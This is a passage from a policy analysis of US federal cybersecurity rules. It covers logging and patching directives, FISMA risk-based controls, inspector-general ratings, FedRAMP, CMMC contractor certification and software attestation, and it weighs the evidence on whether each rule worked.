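The replacement, M-26-14, lets each agency write a logging plan suited to its own risks, above a common minimum. It also fixes the scoring problem by having agencies report the percentage of their systems at each level. To reach the third of the new levels, a system must have the required logs available for at least 90% of its equipment and software. The deadlines are still tight. Agencies have 320 days to bring their systems to the third level, starting when CISA publishes a technical guide. The guide was due by 20 August 2026, so if CISA published on time, agencies have until early July 2027.

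M-21-31 is inconsistent about how long logs must be immediately searchable. Its list of minimum requirements sets six months, but its scale requires only three months at the third level and six at the fourth, which has no deadline. An auditor could therefore find that an agency had reached the required level but not met the minimum. The memo was too demanding for most agencies, but a looser rule would also need a clear test of compliance.

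### A catalogue of flaws that attackers use

Software makers publish patches for thousands of flaws a year, and no large organisation installs all of them at once. The earliest federal deadlines depended on the severity of the flaw. A 2015 directive gave civilian agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws on systems reachable from the internet. A 2019 directive, BOD 19-02, shortened this to 15 days and allowed 30 days for flaws one grade lower.

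Severity scores rate how much damage a flaw could do and how easy it is to exploit, but not whether anyone has exploited it. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a binding directive of November 2021, reported that attackers had used fewer than 4% of all published flaws. It therefore created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA lists a flaw there if it has an official identifier, if reliable evidence shows that attackers are using it, and if a clear remedy exists. Agencies normally had two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw, or six months if its identifier dated from before 2021. CISA granted no waivers. An agency that couldn't apply the remedy had to take the affected equipment off its network.

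This is a very narrow demand, and CISA could partly check it without the agencies' help. Its scanners probe federal systems from the internet every week for flaws. They can't detect flaws visible only from inside a network, so CISA relied on data from the agencies' own monitoring tools to find those. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, agencies that missed the deadlines faced no penalty.

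The two-week limit left time for many attacks. According to CISA, attackers had used 42% of the exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and half within two days. A flaw enters the catalogue only after someone has exploited it, so the directive could not protect the first victims. It could only shorten the time others were exposed to the same flaw.

### How much faster agencies patched

After about two years, CISA officials Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley reported in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000, What Does That Mean* that the share of listed flaws that stayed open for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at federal civilian agencies. It fell by 31% in a comparison group of state and local governments and infrastructure companies that had signed up for CISA's scans but didn't have to obey the directive.

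If both groups had started with 100 long-open flaws per 1,000 listed, the agencies would have ended with 28 and the others with 69. Assuming the agencies would otherwise have improved only as much as the others, the directive removed 41 of the agencies' 100.

That is better evidence than exists for most federal security rules, but the directive was not the only difference between the groups. Federal agencies also had central monitoring tools, extra money after SolarWinds, and pressure from the White House. Different starting points could also distort the comparison, and CISA was assessing its own policy. But the comparison group could use the public catalogue too, which would make the directive's effect look smaller than it was. These biases run in both directions, and the directive seems likely to have had some effect.

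Agencies also fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. In congressional testimony reported by The Record, Goldstein added that agencies' exposure through listed flaws on those systems fell by 79% between fiscal 2022 and 2023, although the catalogue grew.

The security-scanning company Bitsight studied a wider set of organisations, inside and outside government, and found a median repair time of 174 days for listed flaws and 621 for others, The Record reported. Some of that gap would exist without any catalogue, because people hurry to fix a flaw once they hear that criminals are using it. Even 174 days is far longer than two weeks. Tenable, which sells scanning tools, cites a Verizon report that organisations fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. Those figures cover industry in general,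 most of which the directive does not bind.

### Three-day deadlines

CISA replaced BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01 with BOD 26-04 on 10 June 2026. In its announcement, CISA (2026) said that artificial intelligence may further narrow the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. Attackers can locate the flaw by comparing the old code with the patched code, and AI models speed up that comparison. Satter (2026) also reported, in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, that hackers' use of AI was part of the reason for the change.

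The deadline now depends on four yes-or-no questions. Is the flaw in the catalogue? Can strangers reach the affected system over a public network? Can attackers reliably automate the attack? Does a successful attack give total control of the software, or reveal everything on the system? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide for people applying the directive, gives the full set of outcomes:

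| System and flaw | In the catalogue | Not in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed, automatable, total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days |
| Exposed, automatable, partial control | 3 days | 14 days |
| Exposed, not automatable, total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
| Exposed, not automatable, partial control | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not exposed, automatable, total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 60 days |
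| Not exposed, automatable, partial control | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not exposed, not automatable | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

The check for intruders fills a gap in the old rule, because patching a flaw doesn't remove someone who has already used it to get in. The new directive also relaxes some deadlines by letting agencies leave many unlisted flaws on internal systems until the next upgrade, which frees staff to fix the urgent ones.

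The new rule is harder to check than BOD 22-01, under which an inspector needed only the catalogue and a date. Now someone must also judge whether attackers can automate an attack and how much control it would give them. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, says CISA has published such ratings for only 45.8% of flaws, so agencies must rate the rest themselves. An agency can extend its deadline from 14 days to 60 by rating a flaw on a public website "not automatable".

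Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to adopt the new timelines. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, made matching rules mandatory from the same date, so it is too early for compliance figures. But CISA has already set deadlines of a few days. In October 2026 the makers of PHP, a language that runs much of the web, released emergency patches for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported on Tuesday 27 October that hackers were exploiting the flaws and that agencies had until Thursday to apply the patches. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that it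 was still unclear how much damage the attackers had done.

### Are narrow, visible demands met sooner?

One explanation for these results is that agencies meet a demand sooner when it is narrow and when outsiders can see whether they have met it. The record fits this only in part:

| Demand | Narrow? | Visible from the internet? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix catalogued flaws | Yes | Partly | Share open 45 days or more down 72% in two years |
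| Put attack-detection software on 80% of devices | Yes | No | 16 of 23 agencies by August 2023 |
| Log events at every level of criticality | No | No | 3 of 23 agencies by August 2023 |
| Install network-security and data-protection tools | No | No | 21 of 23 agencies unfinished in 2025 |
| Move the Secret Service's public systems to IPv6 | Yes | Yes | Unmet in 2022; no proof of completion by January 2026 |

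The rows for detection software and IPv6 don't fit the explanation well. Nobody can see from the internet whether an agency's laptops run detection software, yet 16 agencies reached the 80% target a month before the deadline. Anyone can test whether a public website supports IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, but GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the Secret Service had still not met OMB's longstanding requirement to adopt it on public-facing systems. GAO also recommended in that audit that the Secret Service update its zero-trust plan, which it did within about two months. Revising a plan costs less than moving working systems to a new protocol, which can also break them.

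Funding explains some of the pattern at least as well as visibility does. CISA allocated $257 million from a 2021 relief law to help agencies with monitoring and detection software, according to GAO, while agencies struggled to fund the storage and staff that logging required. Old systems also slowed logging, although they get in the way of patching too. Funding can't be the whole explanation, because the Department of Homeland Security pays the initial cost of the monitoring programme's tools and agencies still had not finished the network and data parts, partly because they lacked guidance.

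One piece of evidence suggests that visibility matters. The gain was 36 days for listed flaws on internet-facing systems, which CISA's scanners can detect directly, compared with nine days for listed flaws overall. But attackers can also reach these flaws most easily, so a sensible security team would fix them first even if no one was watching.

The scoring also exaggerates the contrast. CISA reported patching as a percentage improvement, while GAO reported logging as a pass or fail for each agency. If CISA had counted only the agencies that fixed every listed flaw on time, patching might have looked like a failure too.

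The size of the job seems the strongest explanation. An agency can fix flaws one at a time, and each fix helps even if the rest never happen. M-21-31 was as precise as the patching directive, but it required changes to every system and, for at least one agency, ten times the log data. A regulator who wants an architectural result could break it into smaller jobs that each help on their own. For example, a requirement to "isolate the systems that hold model weights" gives an inspector little to test in the first year. The regulator could instead require that "by 1 March, no ordinary staff laptop can open a connection to those systems", which covers less but can be tested on that date.

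## Letting agencies choose controls by risk

The zero-trust, logging and patching rules were added to an older system that lets agencies choose many of their own safeguards. Congress created that system in 2002 and revised it in 2014 through the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), which requires each agency to protect its information in proportion to the harm that a loss or failure would cause. NIST's Risk Management Framework sets out a procedure for doing this, which agencies apply to each of their computer systems. In fiscal 2022 the 23 large civilian agencies had 6,218 computer systems.

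### One system from start to finish

Suppose an agency builds a website where scientists apply for research grants. It will hold their bank details and unpublished ideas. After some preparation, the agency takes the site through these steps:

1. *Rate the impact.* Staff judge how much harm would follow if someone read the data, altered it or took the site down. Each answer is low (limited harm), moderate (serious) or high (severe or catastrophic). They choose moderate for reading and altering, and low for an outage, because applicants could send forms by email for a few days. The highest answer sets the rating for the whole site, which is therefore moderate.
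2. *Select a baseline.* NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, contains more than 1,000 controls and enhancements to them. A companion volume picks out 149 for low-impact systems, 287 for moderate and 370 for high, so the grants site starts with 287.
3. *Tailor it.* The agency drops controls that don't apply, such as those on wireless networks if the site uses none. It also fills in blanks. The catalogue requires a system to lock an account after repeated failed logins, for example, but lets the agency decide how many. The agency can add controls or substitute compensating ones, and it records its reasons.
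4. *Implement the controls* and describe each one in a security plan.
5. *Assess them.* Assessors read the documents, interview staff and run tests. Say they find that 12 of the controls are missing or don't work.
6. *Authorise the system.* A senior official reads the findings and the plan for fixing the 12 faults, and decides whether the agency can live with the remaining risk. If so, the official signs an authorization to operate.
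7. *Monitor it.* The agency keeps checking the controls and reports changes to the official, who can withdraw the authorization.

### Where agencies have a choice

The agency starts from 287 controls that NIST has already written, even though people call this process risk-based. The moderate baseline would be a very long prescriptive mandate if a regulator copied it into law. Some controls leave agencies almost no choice, such as multi-factor authentication for every user, which all three baselines include. FISMA also requires agencies to follow OMB's policies and CISA's directives, regardless of their own risk assessments.

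The agency's discretion matters most in rating the impact and authorising the system. If staff had rated every kind of harm as low, the grants site would have started with 138 fewer controls. The framework also sets no number of faults above which the site must stay offline. The official who authorises the site works for an agency that wants it open, and the scientists whose bank details might leak have no say. An AI company deciding how well to guard its weights is in a similar position.

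GAO reported in January 2024 that 5,959 of the 6,218 systems had an authorization in fiscal 2022 and that the other 259 were running without one. Eleven agencies had authorized all their systems, while one had authorized only 54%. These numbers don't show whether the systems were safe or the officials lenient. Red teams, which imitate real attackers, had tested only 318 of the systems, or 5%, so for most systems the official had no recent evidence of how the controls would stand up to a determined intruder.

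### How inspectors general rate an agency

FISMA requires a yearly independent evaluation of each agency's security programme, usually by its inspector general. The 2002 act asked only whether the agency complied with the rules. According to CIGIE's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report* (2024), a review by the inspectors general's joint council, the 2014 revision added the question of whether the programme was effective. Inspectors had been answering mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether staff had received security training. The council and its partners replaced these with a five-level scale:

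- Level 1, ad hoc: the agency has no formal policies and reacts to problems as they come.
- Level 2, defined: it has written policies but doesn't apply them consistently.
- Level 3, consistently implemented: it applies them but doesn't measure how well they work.
- Level 4, managed and measurable: it measures how well they work and makes changes accordingly.
- Level 5, optimized: it also updates them regularly as threats and technology change.

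OMB considers level 4 or above effective. The scale measures how well an agency manages security, which should affect how hard its systems are to break into but isn't the same thing.

CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) lists 25 questions, or metrics. An inspector gives each a level, then combines the levels into scores for ten subject areas, then for six broad functions such as "protect" and "detect", and finally into a rating for the whole programme.

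How inspectors combine scores can change the result. Until 2022, they generally took the most common level. In CIGIE's example, an area has seven metrics, three at level 2 and four at level 4. The most common level is 4, so the area counted as effective. Since 2023 inspectors have used the average, which here is (3 × 2 + 4 × 4) / 7, or about 3.1.

Inspectors general can also depart from the calculated rating if they explain why. In fiscal 2022 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scored level 3 in all five functions then in use, and its inspector general rated the programme effective. The Treasury scored level 3 in three functions and level 4 in the other two, but its inspector general rated its programme ineffective. In 2022 GAO asked OMB to clarify when inspectors general should use their own judgement and to replace the choice between "effective" and "ineffective" with a finer scale.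 OMB has since revised its instructions, though not enough to satisfy GAO. OMB refused to change the scale, which it says already gives enough detail.

### Eight large agencies, or 60% of all agencies

GAO reported that 8 of the 23 large civilian agencies had effective information security programmes in fiscal 2022, compared with seven in 2020 and five in 2021. No year since 2017 had a higher count. OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report* (2024), which has the newest government-wide count, also lists eight large agencies with effective programmes for fiscal 2023.

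CIGIE, however, reports that about 60% of agencies had effective programmes throughout 2020 to 2023. It counted the Defense Department and 60 or so smaller bodies along with the 23. OMB's counts, set against CIGIE's totals, show how much this matters:

| Fiscal year | Large agencies rated effective | Smaller bodies rated effective | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 of 24 | 45 of 62 | 60% |
| 2021 | 5 of 24 | 50 of 62 | 64% |
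| 2022 | 8 of 24 | 43 of 60 | 61% |
| 2023 | 8 of 24 | 43 of 60 | 61% |

Some of the smaller bodies are tiny. For example, Treasury OIG's *The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) gives an effective rating to a council that plans environmental repairs on the Gulf Coast. The 60% figure counts this council the same as the Department of Veterans Affairs, so it is a poor guide to how well the government protects most of its data.

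The smaller bodies' lead may also be partly due to how inspectors rated them. Across the five functions, their scores averaged about 3.2 over the four years, against about 3.1 for the large agencies, yet inspectors rated about 74% of the small bodies effective and only 29% of the large ones. If 74% of the small bodies had averaged level 4, all the others would have had to be at the very bottom of the scale. Using the most common level instead of the average would explain some of the mismatch between scores and ratings. Inspectors probably also accepted level 3 as effective for many small agencies, as the rules allow. CIGIE's example is a small agency with simple systems, for which a higher level might cost more than it was worth.

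More recent ratings cover one agency at a time. *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still 'not effective,' watchdog says* (Bracken, 2026) reported that the IRS had improved in some areas but still fell short overall. *Fed watchdog pushes central bank toward more streamlined IT operations* (Bracken, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve fell from level 4 in fiscal 2024 to level 3 in 2025 and level 2 in 2026. The Fed's inspector general attributed part of the fall to a new scoring method that makes high ratings harder to get, so the two-level drop doesn't mean that the Fed's security got that much worse.

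### What the ratings miss

GAO found that 12 of 24 agency information offices and 10 of 23 inspectors general thought these metrics did not always evaluate a security programme accurately. Fifteen of the information offices wanted more attention to risk and less to compliance, and 21 wanted clearer links to performance goals. For instance, an agency may have to report how many systems it has tested even though no one has said how many would be enough.

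One agency gave GAO an example of how counting systems can mislead. Nine of ten systems are single servers that encrypt their stored data, and the tenth consists of 100,000 devices that hold sensitive data and don't encrypt it. An agency with these systems could truthfully report that 90% of them encrypt stored data, although only 9 of its 100,009 machines do.

OMB replied that adjusting the metrics for an agency's size would make agencies harder to compare, and that changing too many at once would make progress impossible to track. Both objections are fair, but progress is already hard to track. OMB also scores agencies out of 100, using figures from their own information offices. The number scoring above 90 rose from one in fiscal 2022 to 12 in fiscal 2023, when OMB changed how it chose the questions. Inspectors general rated 51 programmes effective in both years.

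An agency can also earn a high rating despite a basic fault. EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) rated the agency at level 4 for fiscal 2025, with 19 of the 25 metrics at that level. The same audit found that software meant to keep sensitive data from leaving the network did not block what looked like social security and credit card numbers.

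One rough test of the ratings is whether well-rated agencies suffer fewer serious breaches. OMB lists 11 major incidents in fiscal 2023, which affected seven of the 23 large civilian agencies. Six of those seven were among the 15 that inspectors had rated ineffective the year before. The seventh was the Justice Department, one of the eight rated effective, where ransomware hit a US Marshals Service computer system. So 40% of the poorly rated agencies had a major incident, against 13% of the others. The difference favours the ratings, but with so few agencies, a split at least this favourable would arise by chance about one time in five. Several of the incidents also began at contractors, and large departments offer more targets.

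### The same process for cloud suppliers

The General Services Administration runs FedRAMP, which applies the framework to cloud services. FedRAMP dates from 2011 and is meant to let many agencies rely on one security review. In the traditional process, a supplier finds an agency to sponsor it, describes how it meets each control in the baseline, and pays an outside assessor to test them. The sponsor then authorises the service, and FedRAMP's staff review the file. This has often taken more than a year, and the supplier may have changed its software many times by the end.

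In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a redesign called 20x. It replaces much of the written description with "key security indicators", short statements of what a secure service should be able to show, and asks suppliers to prove as many of them as possible with automated checks. It also removes the need for a sponsor.

Automated checks can find errors that sampling misses. Suppose a supplier has 2,000 servers and 20 of them are set up wrongly. An assessor who inspects 25 servers at random has about a 78% chance of missing all 20. A program that checks every server each night will find them by the next morning, provided it has been programmed to detect those errors. It can't judge whether an administrator is trustworthy or whether the design makes sense. The indicators also still measure safeguards, so 20x moves only part of the way towards an outcome standard.

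FedRAMP's first 20x pilot, in 2025, approved about a dozen low-impact services. The results suggest reviews can be much quicker, but they provide little evidence about whether the new checks would keep out a capable attacker, because the participants were a small group of volunteers offering low-risk services.

Faster approval also does not ensure that agencies monitor a service after they buy it. In June 2026 GAO examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies. The agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three of the eight systems. Most had a monitoring plan, but they did not always review suppliers' security reports. For three systems, the contracts did not consistently specify how the agency would measure the supplier's performance or enforce the terms. Eight systems are too few to represent the government, and GAO chose the agencies partly because they had authorised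 many cloud services.

The Small Business Administration, one of the four, reached the top logging tier in 2023 and earned level 5 for incident response for fiscal 2025, FedScoop reported. GAO nonetheless told the agency to write procedures for containing security incidents on both cloud systems GAO examined, and to collect and review the logs of one of them. An agency-wide rating can evidently miss gaps in individual systems, including those that suppliers run.

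### Does discretion fail, or do agencies lack the means?

The poor ratings may mean that agencies misuse their freedom: they accept too much risk or write plans they don't carry out, and nobody faces consequences. The inspectors general give this some support. When GAO asked them what had made programmes ineffective, 21 of 24 cited weak management accountability, and seven of those called it a significant factor. In their audit reports for fiscal 2022, the most common causes were unclear or outdated standards and poor checks on whether staff had met them, problems that more money would not necessarily fix.

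On the other reading, agencies lack the budgets, people and modern systems to do well under any rule. Nineteen of the 24 inspectors cited limited resources, and 14 cited trouble finding or keeping qualified staff. Agencies also do badly when rules leave them little choice of controls. Only three of 23 agencies met OMB's detailed logging rules on time. More recently, more than 75% of civilian agencies missed the deadline in a CISA order to apply specific security settings to their cloud software (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*).

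The ratings can't settle the question because they don't isolate the effect of agency discretion. The 20 core metrics that inspectors assess every year reflect presidential priorities, including OMB's zero-trust and logging memos. An agency that falls behind on those mandates can lose marks in an evaluation of its risk-based programme. There is also no comparison group of similar agencies that follow only a fixed list of controls.

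In October 2026 one inspector general rated two agencies at level 2 within a week. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was short of staff, which fits the second reading. The Federal Reserve sets its own budget, and the inspector general credited it with "robust technology capabilities" and investment in security tools. Its weaknesses were that several divisions ran their own computer systems outside the central IT department's control, and that it enforced its policies unevenly. The inspector general also called for closer oversight of exceptions to multi-factor authentication.

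The Fed's case points to decentralisation as a cause, which neither reading covers well. Large agencies are often loose groups of bureaus, and headquarters may not know what systems each bureau has. Officials at the General Services Administration and the National Science Foundation, two of the better performers, told GAO that being centralised had helped them. A fixed list of controls would not make a scattered agency easier to run, but it would help an inspector spot a bureau that had ignored an item.

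Officials at all 24 large agencies told GAO that FISMA had improved their security programmes, and officials at 14 said it had done so to a great extent. They were judging their own work, but the claim is plausible because an agency that must list its systems and test their controls will find faults it would otherwise have missed.

On balance, the record doesn't show that letting agencies choose their controls causes the poor ratings, because agencies do about as badly when OMB or CISA chooses for them. The authorization step is a separate weakness, regardless of an agency's budget. A regulator could keep the rest of the framework but name a few controls that no official inside the organisation may waive.

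## How compliance is checked

Controls that nobody may waive are useful only if someone can check whether an organisation has them. A regulator can accept an attestation, which is the organisation's own signed statement, or it can require an outside assessment, automated scans or a staged attack. Federal agencies have used all of these, and have often found that organisations that claimed to comply did not.

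### What each method can establish

Suppose a rule requires a company to encrypt every laptop that holds sensitive files. In an attestation, an executive signs a statement that the company does this. The executive may be lying, or may have trusted a manager who worked from an old list of laptops. An outside assessor reads the policy, interviews the IT staff and examines a sample of laptops. A scanning tool checks every laptop on the company's network each night, but it misses any that never connect. Testers might take a laptop from an employee's car and try to read the disk.

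| Method | Evidence | What it can establish | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A signed statement, usually based on a self-assessment | Who is to blame if the statement is false | The signer lies, guesses or misunderstands the rule |
| Third-party assessment | Documents, interviews and tests of a sample | The controls were in place where the assessor looked, on that day | The sample misses faults, assessors disagree, or the company picks a lenient one |
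| Automated scan | Readings of settings and software versions | Certain known faults are absent from the machines scanned | The tool misses unlisted machines and new flaws, and can't judge design or staff |
| Live attack test | Attempts by skilled testers to reach a target | A way in exists, if they succeed | The testers lack the skill, time or freedom of a real attacker |

A successful attack test can check an organization's patching, monitoring and response together, which a checklist can't easily do. In 2023 a CISA red team broke into a civilian agency through a web server that lacked a patch for a known flaw. According to CISA's 2024 advisory, the agency took more than two weeks to patch the server after the team reported the problem. The team went undetected for about five months.

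A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. Suppose 50 of 100 companies have a weakness that a skilled attacker could find, and a test team finds such weaknesses 60% of the time. The team breaks into 30 companies and fails at 70, but 20 of the 70 are vulnerable, so a company that passes still has a 29% chance of being open to attack. If a second, equally good team independently tests the 70, it breaks into 12 more, and 8 of the remaining 58 (14%) are vulnerable. The gain from a second test would probably be smaller in practice, because testers with similar training tend to miss the same things.

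### Taking defence contractors at their word

The Defense Department buys from about 200,000 companies. Many hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, such as technical data about weapons. A contract clause, DFARS 7012, gave these companies until the end of 2017 to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST Special Publication 800-171. The requirements are largely prescriptive and include multi-factor authentication and encryption.

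For years the department mostly relied on contractors to report their own compliance, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by a Washington think tank. The department's inspector general tested this in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). The auditors picked 26 of 12,075 contractors but dropped 17, for instance because a contract had expired or did not involve such information. They found deficiencies among the nine that remained in:

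- multi-factor authentication and strong passwords
- finding and fixing software flaws
- protecting data on removable media such as USB sticks
- locking accounts after failed logins or long inactivity
- limiting each user's access to what the job requires
- reviewing records of system activity
- tracking security incidents
- physical security.

The department had done little to find these faults. Its contracting offices had no process for verifying the controls, and they did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information, so they could not always tell which contractors to inspect.

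A second audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022), examined ten contractors that do military research and found that none consistently applied the required controls. Five did not protect data on removable media, four did not enforce multi-factor authentication or strong passwords, and four left unused accounts open. Across the eight areas of weakness listed in their summary, the auditors recorded 22 failures out of a possible 80. The typical contractor had most of the controls and lacked two or three. Those gaps may still be enough for an attacker, and a contractor with so few could easily have believed it was complying.

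The two audits covered 20 contractors, including one from an earlier audit that the 2019 auditors revisited. They show that contractors' own reports were unreliable, but they can't give a failure rate for the whole industry because the 2019 sample was not random.

### The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification

The department's answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it established in 2020 and simplified in 2024. CMMC adds few new security requirements. Its main purpose is to check the old ones, as GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) explains:

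| Level | Information held | Requirements | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | Yearly self-assessment |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | Every three years, by the company itself or, if the information is defence-related, by an outside assessor |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | Every three years, by government assessors |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. Outside assessors examine policies and technical records, interview staff and test selected controls. The assessment firms must pass a government assessment against the same 110 requirements.

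The department planned to introduce all this in four phases. Self-assessment began on 10 November 2025. Outside assessments were to follow on 10 November 2026, government assessments in 2027, and coverage of all relevant contracts in 2028. But on 13 July 2026 the department suspended everything after the first phase. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the department told contracting officers to remove outside and government assessments from current solicitations and contracts. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements and assess themselves, and the government will check some of them.

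MeriTalk reported that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity". Both reasons can be disputed.

The department had estimated that a first outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, CSIS reports. About $31,000 of this would pay the assessor, and the rest would cover the company's own preparation and paperwork. The Small Business Administration estimated that total costs, including the security work itself, could reach $594,000. On these figures, the assessor's fee is about 5% of the total and the whole assessment is about 17%. The two estimates come from different agencies and may not be exactly comparable, but most of the money would apparently go to safeguards that contractors have had to provide since 2017.

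The critics still have a point, because CMMC would have made some companies pay for a duty that had cost them very little while nobody checked it. Some large contractors also demanded Level 2 from subcontractors that didn't handle sensitive information, in case they did later. A company seeking its first defence contract might have to pay all its compliance costs before it earned anything from the contract. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that more than half of respondents to the department's request for comments supported the pause. But the request was titled "Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden", which probably drew many responses from companies that felt burdened.

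GAO counted 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. The department had not assessed what it would do if these were too few, because officials considered the matter outside their control. They planned to rely on waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who wanted thousands of assessors.

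Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren't Ready* (2026) disputes that a shortage of assessors is holding up certification. Summit 7, which sells compliance services to contractors, reported that 1,717 companies had Level 2 certificates by July 2026, including 279 that received them in June. It estimated that assessors could have handled more than 2,900 companies by then.

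Both views can be right. Assessors had time to spare in mid-2026 because relatively few contractors had applied, but they could not have coped if most of the others had applied in the following year. In its 2024 rule, the department expected about 76,600 companies to need an outside assessment eventually. Certificates last three years, so assessors would have to complete about 2,100 assessments a month, nearly eight times the June figure. More people would presumably have trained as assessors as demand grew, though they had less reason to once the department suspended the deadline.

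Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme. According to *CMMC Pause*, an article by the security company Hive Systems, the options include clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and a narrower restart of outside assessments. By the end of October the department had not set a new date.

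The Cyber AB, the private body that accredits the assessors, defends the programme but wants fewer "inconsistent conformity interpretations", which implies that assessors sometimes reach different answers about the same requirement. There also seem to be no published figures comparing thefts from certified and uncertified contractors, so it is unclear how many break-ins certification has prevented, though the certificates may show better compliance than self-assessment did.

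### Penalties for a false attestation

The False Claims Act lets the government punish contractors that misstate their security. A company breaks this law if it knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or a false statement that matters to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive who signs without checking is also at risk. The company can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. A whistleblower, often an employee, can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* points out that a company can be liable even if no one breaks into its systems.

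MORSE Corp, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, paid $4.6 million to settle such a case in 2025. The department's scoring system for the 110 requirements runs from −203 to 110, and a company loses points for each requirement it doesn't meet. According to the Justice Department, MORSE reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 its consultant told it that the true score was −142. MORSE didn't correct its report until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. The whistleblower who brought the case received $851,000.

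The outside consultant found what the self-assessment had missed, but the false score remained on the government's system for more than two years. The law worked because someone came forward, and it can do little about a company whose staff all believe the wrong score or keep quiet.

By a rough calculation, a company that skips $594,000 of security work and risks a $4.6 million settlement saves money on average if its chance of being caught is below 13%. Legal fees, lost contracts and the cost of fixing the faults afterwards would lower the chance needed to deter the company, but many companies probably think their chance of being caught is lower still.

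The lawyers Ramish and Prince (2026) argue in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that the CMMC pause may increase contractors' legal risk, because contractors' own statements are again the main evidence of compliance. Contractors may be poorly prepared for this. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two surveys in which contractors' ability to prove compliance lagged behind their growing confidence, although the companies behind the surveys, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, sell products for this problem.

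### Software suppliers and the common form

After the SolarWinds intrusion, OMB also turned to attestation. Its memorandum M-22-18, of September 2022, told agencies to use software only from producers that attested to following NIST's guidance on secure development. The rule covered new software and major updates to older products. CISA wrote a common form, which the chief executive or an authorised employee had to sign. The signer stated that the company:

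- built its software in secure environments, with measures such as multi-factor authentication, encryption and logging
- made a good-faith effort to use trustworthy sources of code
- kept records of where the components came from
- used automated tools or similar methods to look for vulnerabilities, and dealt with those it found.

A producer could submit an assessment by an approved outside examiner instead of signing. A producer that didn't follow some of the practices could explain how it reduced the risk and give a plan for adopting them. The agency could then decide to keep using the software. Agencies could also ask for a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components.

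OMB postponed the original deadlines in a second memo, M-23-16, and CISA published the final form in March 2024. Agencies had to collect signed forms for critical software by June 2024 and for other software by September. President Biden's executive order of January 2025 would have also required suppliers to send CISA evidence to support their statements. President Trump removed that requirement in June 2025, before it took effect.

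In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (memorandum M-26-05), Vought (2026) withdrew both earlier memos on 23 January 2026. He called their software accounting processes "unproven and burdensome", and argued that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their needs, and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still list their software and hardware and have a policy for judging whether these are secure. They may keep using the common form.

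There are reasonable objections to this change. A supplier with 20 federal customers may now face 20 different questionnaires instead of one form, which could increase the burden that Vought wanted to reduce. Small agencies have few people who can judge how a software company works. The common signed statement also gave the government a definite commitment to hold a supplier to, and now that the form is optional, it gets that commitment only where an agency insists on the form. But a signature alone doesn't make software safer. SolarWinds had published a statement about its security practices before the intrusion. The Securities and Exchange Commission later sued the company, alleging that the statement was false, but dropped the case in November 2025 before trial.

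Neither side has produced much evidence on security. Vought's two-page memo has no figures on what the forms cost or whether suppliers that signed them had fewer vulnerabilities. Supporters of the forms don't seem to have such figures either, and agencies had used the forms for less than two years. "Unproven" is therefore a fair description of both M-22-18 and the policy that replaced it.

### First audits in health care

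HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and others to protect electronic patient records. Its security rule is mostly risk-based, and as a basic step it requires each organisation to analyse the risks to its records. Most organisations had to comply by 2005, but the Department of Health and Human Services did not start an audit programme until 2011.

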